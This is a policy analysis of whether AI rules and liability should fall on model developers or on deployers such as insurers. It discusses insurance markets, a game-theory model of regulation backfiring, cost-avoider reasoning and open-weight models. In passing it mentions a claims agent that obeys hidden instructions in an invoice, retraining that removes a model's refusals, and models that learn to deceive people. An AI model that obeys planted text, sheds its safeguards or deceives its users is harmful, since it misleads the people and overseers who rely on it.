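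CSIS fears that companies will hesitate to use AI they cannot insure. How a lack of insurance affects the pressure that deployers' liability puts on developers depends on the deployer's size. A large deployer without cover must pay for harm from its own assets, so it has more reason to choose a safe model than if it had a policy that cost the same whatever model it used. A small company may stop using AI, or go ahead and risk bankruptcy, in which case its liability does little to influence the developer. Neither company has an insurer to check the model for it.

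Some specialist insurers offer the kind of cover that could help deployers' duties reach developers. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, and underwriters at Beazley ask clients how they govern their use of AI before offering cover. But CSIS reports that such policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client, and considers them a niche.

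### Whether insurers could act as private regulators

The case for optimism about insurance rests largely on history. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that insurers profit by reducing risk. Lower losses let them cut premiums and win customers, and once they have sold a policy, they gain directly from every accident they prevent. They can require clients to follow a safety standard, inspect them and charge careful ones less.

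Trout was replying to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers will price AI cover in ways that encourage safety. He partly agrees, because cyber insurers have sometimes found it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent harm. After some attacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. More recently, according to Trout, insurers have begun to scan clients' systems continuously and to insist on controls such as multi-factor authentication. CSIS is more sceptical. It notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and says that insurers never developed a way to verify clients' security well enough to make them safer.

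A carrier could also collect evidence that no single deployer has. If it covered 150 insurers the size of the one in the running example, their claims agents would handle three million claims a year. If no serious failure occurred, the carrier could rule out failure rates above one in a million, provided that all the agents behave alike and clients detect and report failures. The carrier would also have to know which client uses which model, and carriers currently lack that information.

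Premiums might slow the spread of risky uses even when carriers have poor information. Trout points out that a carrier can base premiums on a client's size, sector and scale of deployment without judging its precautions. For example, if an insurance company used an AI agent to handle claims, and its own premium rose with the number of claims the agent handled, it would automate fewer of them. However, the premium per claim would be the same whichever model the company chose, so it would give the developer of a safer model no advantage.

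Cars are the most encouraging precedent for deployer-only rules, because manufacturers changed what they built even though motorists were the insured party. Massachusetts required motorists to carry liability insurance from 1927, and insurers later funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959. CSIS credits the institute's crash-test ratings with influencing car design for decades. The change was slow and relied on public tests that any buyer could use. Trout notes that insurers also lobbied for mandatory airbags, which suggests that pressure from insured drivers was not enough to get every worthwhile safety feature into cars.

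Workplace machinery is a less certain precedent. Employers deployed machines that other companies had built. After American states made employers liable for injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and engineers into factories, and Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But the fall could have come from guards, training and shorter shifts as well as from safer machines, so it does not show how much employers' liability led manufacturers to build safer machines.

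Trout and colleagues describe a similar process among companies that sell AI products. Smaller ones buy insurance to win contracts with large customers, and carriers insure them only if they adopt certain safeguards. The three writers give no figures for how often this happens, and two of them founded the AI insurance company that employs Trout. Their example also concerns downstream developers, so it doesn't show that the pressure reaches the company that trained the model.

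For catastrophes, Trout uses the example of nuclear power, where insurers inspect plants and rate their safety. By the 1970s they estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor years, which was the right order of magnitude, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, so insurers can examine each one closely. They could do the same for the five to ten American companies that train frontier models, but not for every company that uses one.

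Trout would prefer AI companies to set up a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders, and pay premiums according to their own risks. The mutual would inspect its members and fund safety research. He also supports clearer liability for developers in catastrophes, with no need to prove negligence. If a law made only deployers liable, developers would have less to insure and less reason to join.

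## How a safety rule on one firm changes what the other firm does

A law could also set a minimum safety standard that the claims agent must meet before the insurer may use it. Version A assumes that developers would respond to such a duty by supplying safer models (A4). But they might do less, knowing that the insurer has to make up the difference. In Fast Company Middle East, Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, compares this to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on large suppliers. The suppliers could then relax their own checks.

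*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this concern mathematically. In the paper, a rule backfires if it leaves the finished product less safe than it would have been without the rule.

### The order of play

The model has one developer and one downstream firm, which adapts the developer's AI model and sells the resulting product. In the running example, the insurer is the downstream firm, and the money its agent saves takes the place of revenue.

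1. A regulator announces a safety floor for the developer's model, θ_G, and one for the finished product, θ_D. A floor of zero means no rule.
2. The two firms agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds a model with safety level β₀, which must be at least θ_G.
4. The downstream firm raises the safety level to β₁, which must be at least θ_D.
5. The product earns revenue, and the firms divide it as agreed.

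Either firm can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version of the game, safety is the only thing the firms invest in, and their payoffs are

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀² for the developer

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)² for the downstream firm

Here r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and δ is the developer's share of it. The constants c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each firm. Each firm's cost grows with the square of its safety work, so doing twice as much costs four times as much.

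### How a floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.5

Let c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1, and let the firms split the revenue evenly. The downstream firm moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. It earns 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds, and the cost of a further unit is twice the amount it has already added, so it stops at 0.25, whatever the developer did before. The developer faces the same trade-off and also invests 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 in revenue minus a cost of 0.25², or 0.1875.

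Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the finished product, which the firms already exceed, and none for the developer. If the developer invests nothing, the downstream firm must do all the work to meet the floor, at a cost of 0.49², or 0.2401. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it makes a profit of 0.0049 and stays in the market. Safety falls to 0.49, and the developer earns 0.245 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it earned before.

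By the same reasoning, the floors that lower safety are those between 0.375 and 0.5. A developer that invests nothing earns θ_D/2, which is more than 0.1875 when θ_D is above 0.375. If θ_D is 0.5 or more, the product has to be at least as safe as it was without the rule. A floor of 0.37 changes nothing, but a floor of 0.38 makes the developer stop investing, and safety drops from 0.5 to 0.38.

A regulator might set such a floor by accident. It may not know how safe products already are, or it may choose a single floor for hospitals, law firms and banks, which start from different levels of safety. It would also struggle to notice the mistake, since every product would comply with the rule.

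Other combinations of floors, still with an even split, have these effects:

| Floors | Developer invests | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Downstream firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the finished product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 on the finished product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer's model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
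| 0.5 on the model, 1 on the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict floor on the downstream firm alone raises safety. With a floor of 1, the downstream firm would lose money if it had to meet the floor by itself, so the developer invests just enough to keep its customer in the market. This is a version of the response A4 predicts. However, the developer's payoff more than doubles while the downstream firm's profit falls to zero, and a downstream firm with slightly higher costs would need more help to stay in the market.

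A floor on the developer alone can't backfire in this model. The downstream firm keeps adding 0.25 because each unit of safety earns it the same amount as before, so premise B4 of Version B holds. But a developer that had to invest more than about 0.68 would make a loss and withdraw, so the rule can't raise final safety above about 0.93.

In the model, a weak rule does damage only if it falls mainly on the downstream firm and is set just below the level of safety the firms would reach without it. The headline of Yildirim's *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (2026), a Gizmodo article on the study's publication that July in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, omits both conditions.

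### How general the effect is

Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on the downstream firm backfires in every game of this type in which both firms receive part of the revenue. The reason is that a floor just below the unregulated level allows the developer to save a substantial amount of work at almost no loss of revenue. If the floor is lower than the unregulated level by a small amount ε, the developer loses δrε in revenue. When it can stop investing altogether, it saves the full cost of its earlier work, which is δ²r²/4c₀. Cutting its investment therefore pays if

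ε < δr/4c₀

If the two firms split the revenue evenly and the other values are set to 1, the limit is 0.125 and the range covers floors from 0.375 to 0.5. If the developer receives only 20% of the revenue, the range shrinks to floors from 0.45 to 0.5.

When the developer's share is very large, the downstream firm can't afford to do all the work. The developer must therefore keep investing something, but it still cuts back, and the theorem holds.

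In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues extended the proof to firms that invest in both performance and safety. The extended proof holds unless work on one makes the other so expensive that, without regulation, the firms would neglect one of them. They also solved a game with an even split for 105,651 pairs of floors and found one region where the rules backfired and another where they made both firms better off.

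An even split is a restrictive assumption, because the firms could change their contract in response to a rule. The March version of the paper therefore lets them learn the floor first and then choose the revenue split that maximises their combined payoff. With a floor of 0.49, they give the developer almost 88% of the revenue. The downstream firm's share no longer covers the cost of meeting the floor alone, so the developer invests 0.245, half of the total. The new contract avoids most of the waste, since the firms' combined payoff is 0.37, compared with 0.375 without a rule and 0.25 under the even split. But safety still falls to 0.49, and the downstream firm earns nothing.

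The same formulas imply that this kind of bargain narrows the range of harmful floors to roughly 0.44 to 0.5. At lower floors, the firms earn more by giving the developer a share so small that it no longer gains from cutting its investment. Floors also backfired in simulations with other bargaining rules, including one that maximises the smaller of the two payoffs.

### Why both firms can gain from joint rules

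Requiring safety levels of at least 0.5 for the model and 1 for the finished product doubles safety and raises each firm's payoff from 0.1875 to 0.25. This seems odd, because the firms could have chosen the same levels without a regulator.

Cooperation is difficult because each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue that work creates. If both firms promised to invest 0.5, the developer would have to invest first. The downstream firm would then earn 0.25 by keeping its promise but 0.3125 by investing only 0.25. That would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it earns without any agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't invest the extra amount. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting.

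Joint floors solve the problem because neither firm can go back on its promise. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device, and suggest that it might explain why some firms ask for regulation. Their second theorem considers floors that require a little more from each firm than it would do voluntarily. If the developer has to do ε more, and the finished product has to be 2ε safer, the payoffs change by

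δrε − c₀ε² for the developer

(1 − δ)rε − c₁ε² for the downstream firm

Both amounts are positive when ε is small. In the worked example, each firm gains 0.5ε − ε². The gain is largest at ε = 0.25 (floors of 0.5 and 1) and disappears at ε = 0.5 (floors of 0.75 and 1.5). Higher floors would make the product safer still but leave both firms worse off than with no rule. The firms' support for a floor is poor evidence that it is high enough, because neither firm's payoff includes harm to claimants and other third parties.

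Rules that bind both firms can still make the product less safe. Suppose the regulator sets floors of 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the finished product. The developer then invests 0.1, earns 0.215 and leaves the rest to the downstream firm, so safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45. In this example, the regulator can rule out backfiring by requiring the developer to invest at least 0.25, the amount it would have invested without regulation.

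A contract could in principle replace the joint rule. The developer might agree that the downstream firm receives its share of the revenue only if the finished product reaches a safety level of 1. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that their result can be read as showing that a simple revenue split is a poor contract, and they leave other contracts to future research. Such a contract would depend on a court being able to verify the safety level. Developers' standard terms also contain few promises about safety, as the previous section showed.

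### What changes when buyers do not pay for safety

In the examples so far, every unit of safety brings in the same revenue. Buyers must therefore be able to see how safe a product is and be willing to pay for it. The downstream firm also knows exactly what the developer has done. So the model has no information asymmetry, although both versions of the economic argument start from one.

The model's implications for buyers who can't judge safety, or don't care about it, depend on what happens as r falls. With an even split and both cost constants at 1, safety without rules is r/2, and safety floors between 3r/8 and r/2 backfire.

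| Revenue per unit of safety (r) | Safety without rules | Floors on the finished product that backfire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1875 to 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0375 to 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | None |

The worst possible loss, r/8, shrinks with the price, because a developer whose customers do not reward safety has little safety investment to withdraw.

In the simplest version of the game, the firms would also leave the market under any positive floor once r reached zero, because safety is their only source of revenue. The version with performance is more useful here. If buyers pay 1 for each unit of performance and nothing for safety, and the other assumptions stay the same, each firm earns 0.1875 from performance and neither invests in safety.

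Requiring a safety level of at least 0.2 in the finished product makes the downstream firm spend 0.2², or 0.04, and raises safety from zero to 0.2. The developer still invests nothing in safety, so A4 fails even though the rule makes the product safer. Applying the same minimum only to the developer also raises safety to 0.2, but the developer pays instead. If the law requires 0.1 from the developer and 0.2 from the finished product, each firm spends 0.01, which halves the total cost.

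When the market pays nothing for safety, the safety level in this example no longer depends on which firm the law binds. Joint rules still have an advantage, but only because splitting the work equally between the two firms costs less than having one do it all. Neither firm would welcome joint rules, since extra safety brings in no revenue. This is why both theorems for two attributes require the market to reward safety as well as performance.

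The warning about backfiring therefore matters most for faults that customers notice, such as routine errors in claims, where a lax rule on insurers might lead developers to do less. Buyers will pay almost nothing to prevent a rare catastrophe that mostly harms outsiders, so a rule on insurers would displace little investment, though it might also achieve little.

The model's support for B4 also depends on how buyers reward safety. Suppose they pay for safety only up to a level of 0.5. Without rules, the firms still invest 0.25 each. If the law requires the developer to invest 0.4, the downstream firm cuts its investment from 0.25 to 0.1, since anything more earns it nothing, and final safety remains at 0.5. A developer-only rule can therefore fail for much the same reason as a deployer-only rule, though here safety stays the same instead of falling.

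### One number and one developer

Treating safety as a single number implies that the insurer can make up for any work the developer leaves undone. The insurer can partly do so for protection against hidden instructions, but much less for safeguards against the release of training data.

If a product is only as safe as its weaker part, the developer can't rely on the insurer to make up for an unsafe model. An insurer that needed a finished product with a safety level of 0.49 would have to buy a model at least that safe, and a developer that did nothing to improve safety would lose the sale. A rule on deployers alone would therefore also put pressure on the developer, provided that the insurer could tell which models were safe enough.

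Another assumption in the model is that the downstream firm can only add safety. But adapting an AI system to perform better at a particular task can weaken its safeguards, a problem that Laufer and colleagues mention as a topic for further research. In that case, a rule on the developer alone would not cover the firm that weakened the safeguards.

A second developer could prevent backfiring. Under a floor of 0.49, the downstream firm earns only 0.0049 if its supplier invests nothing. If a rival developer offered a model with a safety level of 0.25 for the same share of revenue, the downstream firm would earn 0.1875 by switching, and the rival would earn the same amount. The downstream firm would therefore have a strong reason to switch, as long as it could see the difference between the two models.

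Competition can also reduce safety. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn on companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. In their model, each company devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more companies enter the race. Commitment helps here too, because a company that can credibly promise to be cautious gives its rivals a reason to slow down. But this commitment has to hold between competing developers, whereas the joint rule binds a developer and its customer.

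Laufer and colleagues leave competition among developers and among downstream firms to future work. They prove that a safety floor can do harm, but Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that their model does not measure the effect of any existing law, and that policymakers can't use it to choose among liability, audits, taxes and other instruments.

### When a rule on downstream firms helps consumers

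*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies a market in which two competing downstream firms pay a single developer to fine-tune its model on their data. The paper measures consumer surplus, which is how much more a product is worth to consumers than they pay for it, and does not examine safety.

In their model too, a measure aimed at one layer changes investment throughout the chain. Rules that make downstream prices easier to compare lower those prices, but downstream firms then earn less from a better product and may invest less in fine-tuning. Such rules benefit consumers only if computing or data preparation is expensive, while subsidies for fine-tuning compute benefit them only if those costs are low.

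By contrast, policies that strengthen competition on quality among downstream firms always benefit consumers in the model. One example is the US Federal Trade Commission's action against companies that make misleading claims about their AI products. These policies reduce downstream firms' profits and increase the developer's, so a developer might well support them. If the result carries over to safety, a rule that applies only to downstream firms could still improve the product, provided it helps customers recognise better products.

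## Whether a rule should follow the market failure or the party best placed to prevent harm

Shoppers can't see what is in a tin of soup. This is a demand-side failure, but food laws correct it by regulating the producer, who must print a label. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives an example from earlier in the supply chain. In the United States, a company that sells a food additive must put "adequate directions for use" on the label, so that the food producers who buy it stay within safe limits.

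The reverse also happens. Car makers have little commercial reason to protect pedestrians, who don't buy the car, but the law reduces much of that danger by imposing speed limits and driving tests on motorists.

Both cases contradict the premise shared by Versions A and B (A3 and B3) that intervention should act on the side of the market where the failure lies. A market failure is a reason to intervene, and it shows what has to change. Buyers may need information they lack, or someone may have to bear a cost that now falls on strangers. But the failure doesn't show who can make that change most cheaply. If insurers can't judge a model, the law could require each of them to investigate it, or require the developer to tell them what it already knows, which may cost far less.

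### The cheapest cost avoider

The rival principle comes from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. He wanted to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention.

In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test, arguing that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. Knowledge matters under this principle too, since a firm can't weigh a risk it doesn't know about, but the firm also needs control. The developer may know exactly how often its model obeys hidden text and still have no say in whether the claims agent can release money.

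People will often disagree about who the cheapest cost avoider is. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of an AI system producing plausible but false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, a platform could have labelled the answer, and the user could have checked it. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest starting with developers and deployers when a system fails unpredictably, and with the end user when someone misuses it on purpose. For material that is harmful in any context, such as images of child sexual abuse, they suggest making every firm in the production chain liable for the whole harm.

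Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* proposes starting instead from the interest at risk, such as privacy or physical safety, and using it to shape the duties of everyone involved. Lawmakers would still have to decide who does what.

### One deployer or ten

The answer can depend on how many deployers use the model. Suppose each deployer's use causes $10 million of expected harm. A deployer can prevent 60% of the harm from its own use by spending $1 million on human review. The developer can prevent 70% of the harm from everyone's use by retraining the model once, for $3 million. If both act, retraining leaves 30% of the harm and review leaves 40% of that, so 12% of the original harm remains, or $1.2 million per deployer.

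The table adds the cost of the precautions to the cost of the remaining harm.

| Who acts | One deployer | Ten deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 + $10m = $10m | $0 + $100m = $100m |
| Deployers only | $1m + $4m = $5m | $10m + $40m = $50m |
| Developer only | $3m + $3m = $6m | $3m + $30m = $33m |
| Both | $4m + $1.2m = $5.2m | $13m + $12m = $25m |

With one deployer, it is cheapest for the deployer to act alone. Once it reviews the agent's decisions, retraining would cost $3 million and prevent only another $2.8 million of harm. With ten deployers, the same retraining would prevent another $28 million, so the developer and the deployers should all act. With N deployers, the total cost in millions of dollars is 5N if only the deployers act, 3 + 3N if only the developer acts, and 3 + 2.2N if both do. Joint action is therefore cheapest when there are two or more deployers.

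None of these figures depends on who lacks information or who suffers the harm, so the two principles can easily diverge. If a single deployer uses the model and all the harm falls on strangers, the failure is on the supply side, but the deployer is the cheapest cost avoider. If ten deployers bear all the harm but can't judge the model, the failure is on the demand side. But a duty on deployers alone would cost $17 million more than one on the developer alone, unless prices and contracts lead the developer to retrain the model anyway.

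With ten deployers, a rule that gets only the deployers to act costs $25 million more than joint action, while one that gets only the developer to act costs $8 million more. This gap widens as more firms use the same model.

The example assumes that review and retraining catch different errors. If human reviewers caught only errors that retraining would remove anyway, joint action with ten deployers would cost $43 million, and the developer should act alone. Looking for a single cheapest cost avoider therefore works best when the available precautions duplicate each other.

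### Rules before harm or liability after it

Lawmakers also have to choose between safety rules and liability. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for that choice. Liability uses the firm's own knowledge, because a firm that expects to pay for harm can choose its precautions itself. It works badly when the firm can't pay or victims don't sue.

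| Consideration | Wrongful refusals by a large insurer | A catastrophe caused by a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk, the firm or the regulator? | The insurer, which is a reason for liability | Usually the developer, a reason for liability, though neither may understand the risk |
| Can the firm pay for the harm? | Yes, a reason for liability | Perhaps not, a reason for rules |
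| Will victims sue? | Rarely, because the sums are small, a reason for rules | Only if someone can trace the harm to the model, a reason for rules |
| What does administration cost? | Inspecting every insurer's agent is expensive, a reason for liability | There are few developers to inspect, which makes rules cheaper |

Liability may not deter harm if few victims sue, even when everything else favors it. In an earlier example, the claims agent underpaid 200 claims a year by $1,000 each. If one claimant in twenty sues and wins, the insurer pays $10,000 for $200,000 of harm, so it would not spend $50,000 on a review that prevented all the underpayments. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding twenty times the loss. A rule requiring the review would not depend on lawsuits, but it would impose the same $50,000 cost on insurers whose agents rarely make mistakes.

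Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows why each instrument is flawed when used alone. The regulator knows too little about the risk to set the right standard, and liability deters less when a firm might escape paying for the harm it causes. Using both together is generally better. Shavell's considerations are about choosing between instruments, not between developer and deployer, but they can favor different instruments for each firm. For example, an insurer that deploys an AI agent could face liability for the agent's mistakes, while the developer faces safety rules for catastrophic risks.

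### When the deployer cannot pay

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, ask whether manufacturers should pay when a customer harms someone else while using their product. In their economic model, manufacturers should not pay if customers can pay for all the harm they cause. If customers have limited assets but are otherwise alike, the best rule is "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the customer pays first and the manufacturer covers the rest. In an earlier version of the paper, Hay and Spier (2003) explain that if insolvent customers alone are liable, customers take too little care, manufacturers include too few safety features, and people use the product too much.

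The example with one deployer shows how the rule might work for AI, if we treat the $10 million of harm as certain. A deployer with only $2 million gains nothing by spending $1 million on human review, because the remaining $4 million of harm would bankrupt it anyway. Under residual liability, the developer has to pay the other $8 million, so it has a reason to reduce the harm. If it retrains the model for $3 million, it still owes $1 million in damages, for a total of $4 million. If it gives the deployer a $1 million discount in return for reviewing every decision, it owes $2 million in damages, for a total of $3 million. The developer therefore chooses the precaution that is also cheapest for society, provided it can check that the deployer does the review.

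The rule distorts how much people buy if those who value the product most are also more or less likely than others to cause harm, and it distorts product safety if some customers are richer than others. Hay and Spier find that holding only customers liable may be more efficient in either case. AI deployers range from global banks to start-ups with three employees, so both problems could arise. A developer that charged everyone the same price would make careful customers pay for the damage that careless ones could not cover.

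### The case for regulating uses

In its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government proposed to regulate how organisations use AI, not the technology itself. Existing regulators would apply a common set of principles in their own sectors. The White House took a similar approach in a framework it released in March 2026. According to MacCleery's critical commentary, *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (2026), the White House told Congress to rely on sectoral rules and industry-led standards, create no new regulator and shield developers from liability. Developers would then face neither a safety rule nor the threat of damages, and only their customers would be left to put pressure on them.

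The best argument for regulating uses is that harm depends on context. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that "AI safety is not a model property". Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a model uses the same ability to write phishing emails and ordinary marketing copy. Rules on use can separate the two more precisely than rules on models can. An insurance regulator, for example, also already knows what a wrongful refusal is and which insurers to visit.

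However, someone then has to monitor each use, and the deployer may lack the means or the incentive. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive people, would arise while the developer trains the model. Users would have little ability to detect them. A duty on users also makes little sense if the danger is that the system defrauds them.

Rules on use can be expensive as well. HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI decisions affecting people's access to jobs, insurance and other services. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill, an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. A court might have rejected that reading, but an employer that skipped the documents would have risked breaking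 the law.

An opponent of restrictions on models can still want developers to do more. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues against banning open-weight models and recommends policing API access. The companies that provide this access are often the developers, and Stout suggests they may be the cheapest cost avoiders for misuse because they can see accounts, payments and query patterns.

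He cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had harvested more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, so each one might have looked like an ordinary customer's. Only a company that could compare the accounts was likely to notice the pattern.

### The case for regulating frontier developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, is an early statement of the opposite position. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. If a capability can spread within months, the easiest time to act is before release, when only the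 developer has the model.

Several proposals now follow this approach. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) mentions mandatory testing before release, independent evaluations, and a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American securities brokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in the summer of 2026, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft praised the idea. Their approval is weak evidence that it would protect third parties, because firms can gain from a standard that is still too low for those parties, as the previous section showed.

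In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. When a developer uses its own model internally, there is no separate deployer, so the market failure lies with the same party that is best placed to prevent harm.

Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but call them wholly incomplete. AI models depend on data brokers and cloud companies, and reach people through search engines and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart think the United States never properly regulated these markets, and they want a new expert agency with broader powers. Rules on developers also restrict harmless uses. A model that can discuss virology in detail might help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, and the developer often can't tell which.

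Advocates of regulating developers also disagree about what should trigger the rules. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of at least $100 million. That month, OpenAI introduced o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it almost certain that o1-mini fell below the computing threshold. A trigger based on dangerous behaviour would avoid this problem but give developers a reason not to look for such behaviour.

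Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company, for example any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare frontier developers to banks rather than drug makers, because the safety of frontier systems depends on continuous monitoring and security. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, while a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A rule on the company could also cover theft of research secrets or sabotage by staff, neither of which is a feature of a particular model.

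They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that a model isn't safe or unsafe by itself, but they conclude that regulators should examine the company that runs the model as well as the customer that uses it.

A developer might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that few companies could hide at the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models developed by companies below the threshold. Ball has joined OpenAI since co-writing the paper, according to Stout.

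### The case for liability first

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, would rely mainly on liability and divide it according to the source of the risk. Writing while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, they objected that preventive rules encourage firms to look for ways around them. Their scheme distinguishes systems that stay much the same after installation from those that need continual updating. It also distinguishes problems caused by outside circumstances, such as missing data or a changing world, from those caused by people trying to manipulate the system.

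| Source of the problem | System installed once | System continually updated |
|---|---|---|
| Outside circumstances | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| Manipulation and other strategic behaviour | Deployer liable | Developer and deployer jointly liable |

Their example of a system installed once is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. The developer should supply an update if the country changes its plates, and the car park's operator should bear the loss if someone enters with a fake plate. The claims agent is closer to a system that needs continual updating, so both firms would be liable for the invoice with hidden text. Kretschmer and colleagues expect joint liability to encourage cooperation, since a quick correction may need work from both. They would also forbid developers from using contracts to pass customers the duty to correct unlawful outputs.

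We can't always tell from the source of a problem who can fix it most easily. Suppose a new building code makes roof repairs more expensive, and an insurer's AI claims agent keeps approving too little money for them. The scheme would make the developer liable because the change came from outside. But the insurer hears about the code first and could correct the agent's instructions in an afternoon.

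Kretschmer and colleagues allow for bans on AI whose risks resemble those of nuclear technology. For permitted systems, their scheme has the same weaknesses that Shavell identified in liability.

They also doubt that human oversight is a reliable precaution, partly because people may react too late. In the example with ten deployers, if review caught only 20% of the errors left after the developer retrained the model, it would cost each deployer $1 million but prevent only $600,000 of harm, so the developer should act alone.

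### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published an open-weight model, it can't monitor the copies or restore a safeguard that someone has removed. Williams and colleagues therefore think many possible duties on developers would be impractical for open models. The developer can best prevent harm before publication, when it can test what the model could do after modification and decide whether to release it.

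For open models, Kretschmer and colleagues would place liability first on the deployer that adapts the model for a specific purpose. This works if the deployer is an insurer, which can be identified and can pay damages, but not if it is an anonymous criminal. Residual liability would then fall on the developer. But a developer that gives its model away can't raise its price to cover the liability or require precautions by contract, so it might stop publishing models. Stout would regard that as a loss for security as well as competition, because billions of devices need protection that is cheaper than a $200-a-month subscription to a frontier model.

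The developer may also be abroad. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. As Stout explains, the American government can restrict exports to a foreign company, but that would not prevent someone in the United States from downloading a model the company has already published. A domestic insurer that uses the model is much easier to regulate.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that today's frontier risks will eventually come from open models on consumer hardware unless governments intervene. The party best placed to prevent harm might then be a potential victim, such as a power company that can secure its own systems, rather than the developer or deployer. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would support massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous capabilities became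 widespread.

### A customer that removes the safeguards

A downstream developer can undo some of the original developer's safety work, for example by retraining a model to answer requests for advice on chemical weapons that it used to refuse. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that such retraining is fairly cheap and leaves most of the model's abilities intact. Safeguards can also weaken by accident when a model is trained on ordinary, harmless data. Other modifications make a model more capable. In one study they cite, most of the techniques examined improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

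A company that removes safeguards on purpose could have avoided the harm by leaving them alone. If an insurer weakens them accidentally by training the model on old claims letters, the developer is more likely than the insurer to know about the danger and could easily warn it.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers, and legal duties for the original developers, who would have to consider how customers might modify their models. Regulating every downstream developer would be difficult because there are so many. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from more than 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. There are also few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, though this may be because harm is hard to link to a modification.

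Duties on the original developer would leave gaps, however. It might ban useful modifications to protect itself, or have a subsidiary carry out training that the law forbids it to do. If the evidence eventually justifies regulating downstream developers, Williams and colleagues would ask three questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
2. Has the downstream developer intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards?
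3. Does it have any other reason to believe that its changes could have created an unacceptable risk?

A company that answers yes to the first question and to either of the others would have to register its modification and show either that the risk remains acceptable or that it has taken effective measures against it. A warning from the original developer could count as a reason under the third question, so the insurer in the example might have no duty until the developer warned it.

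### An agent with too much access

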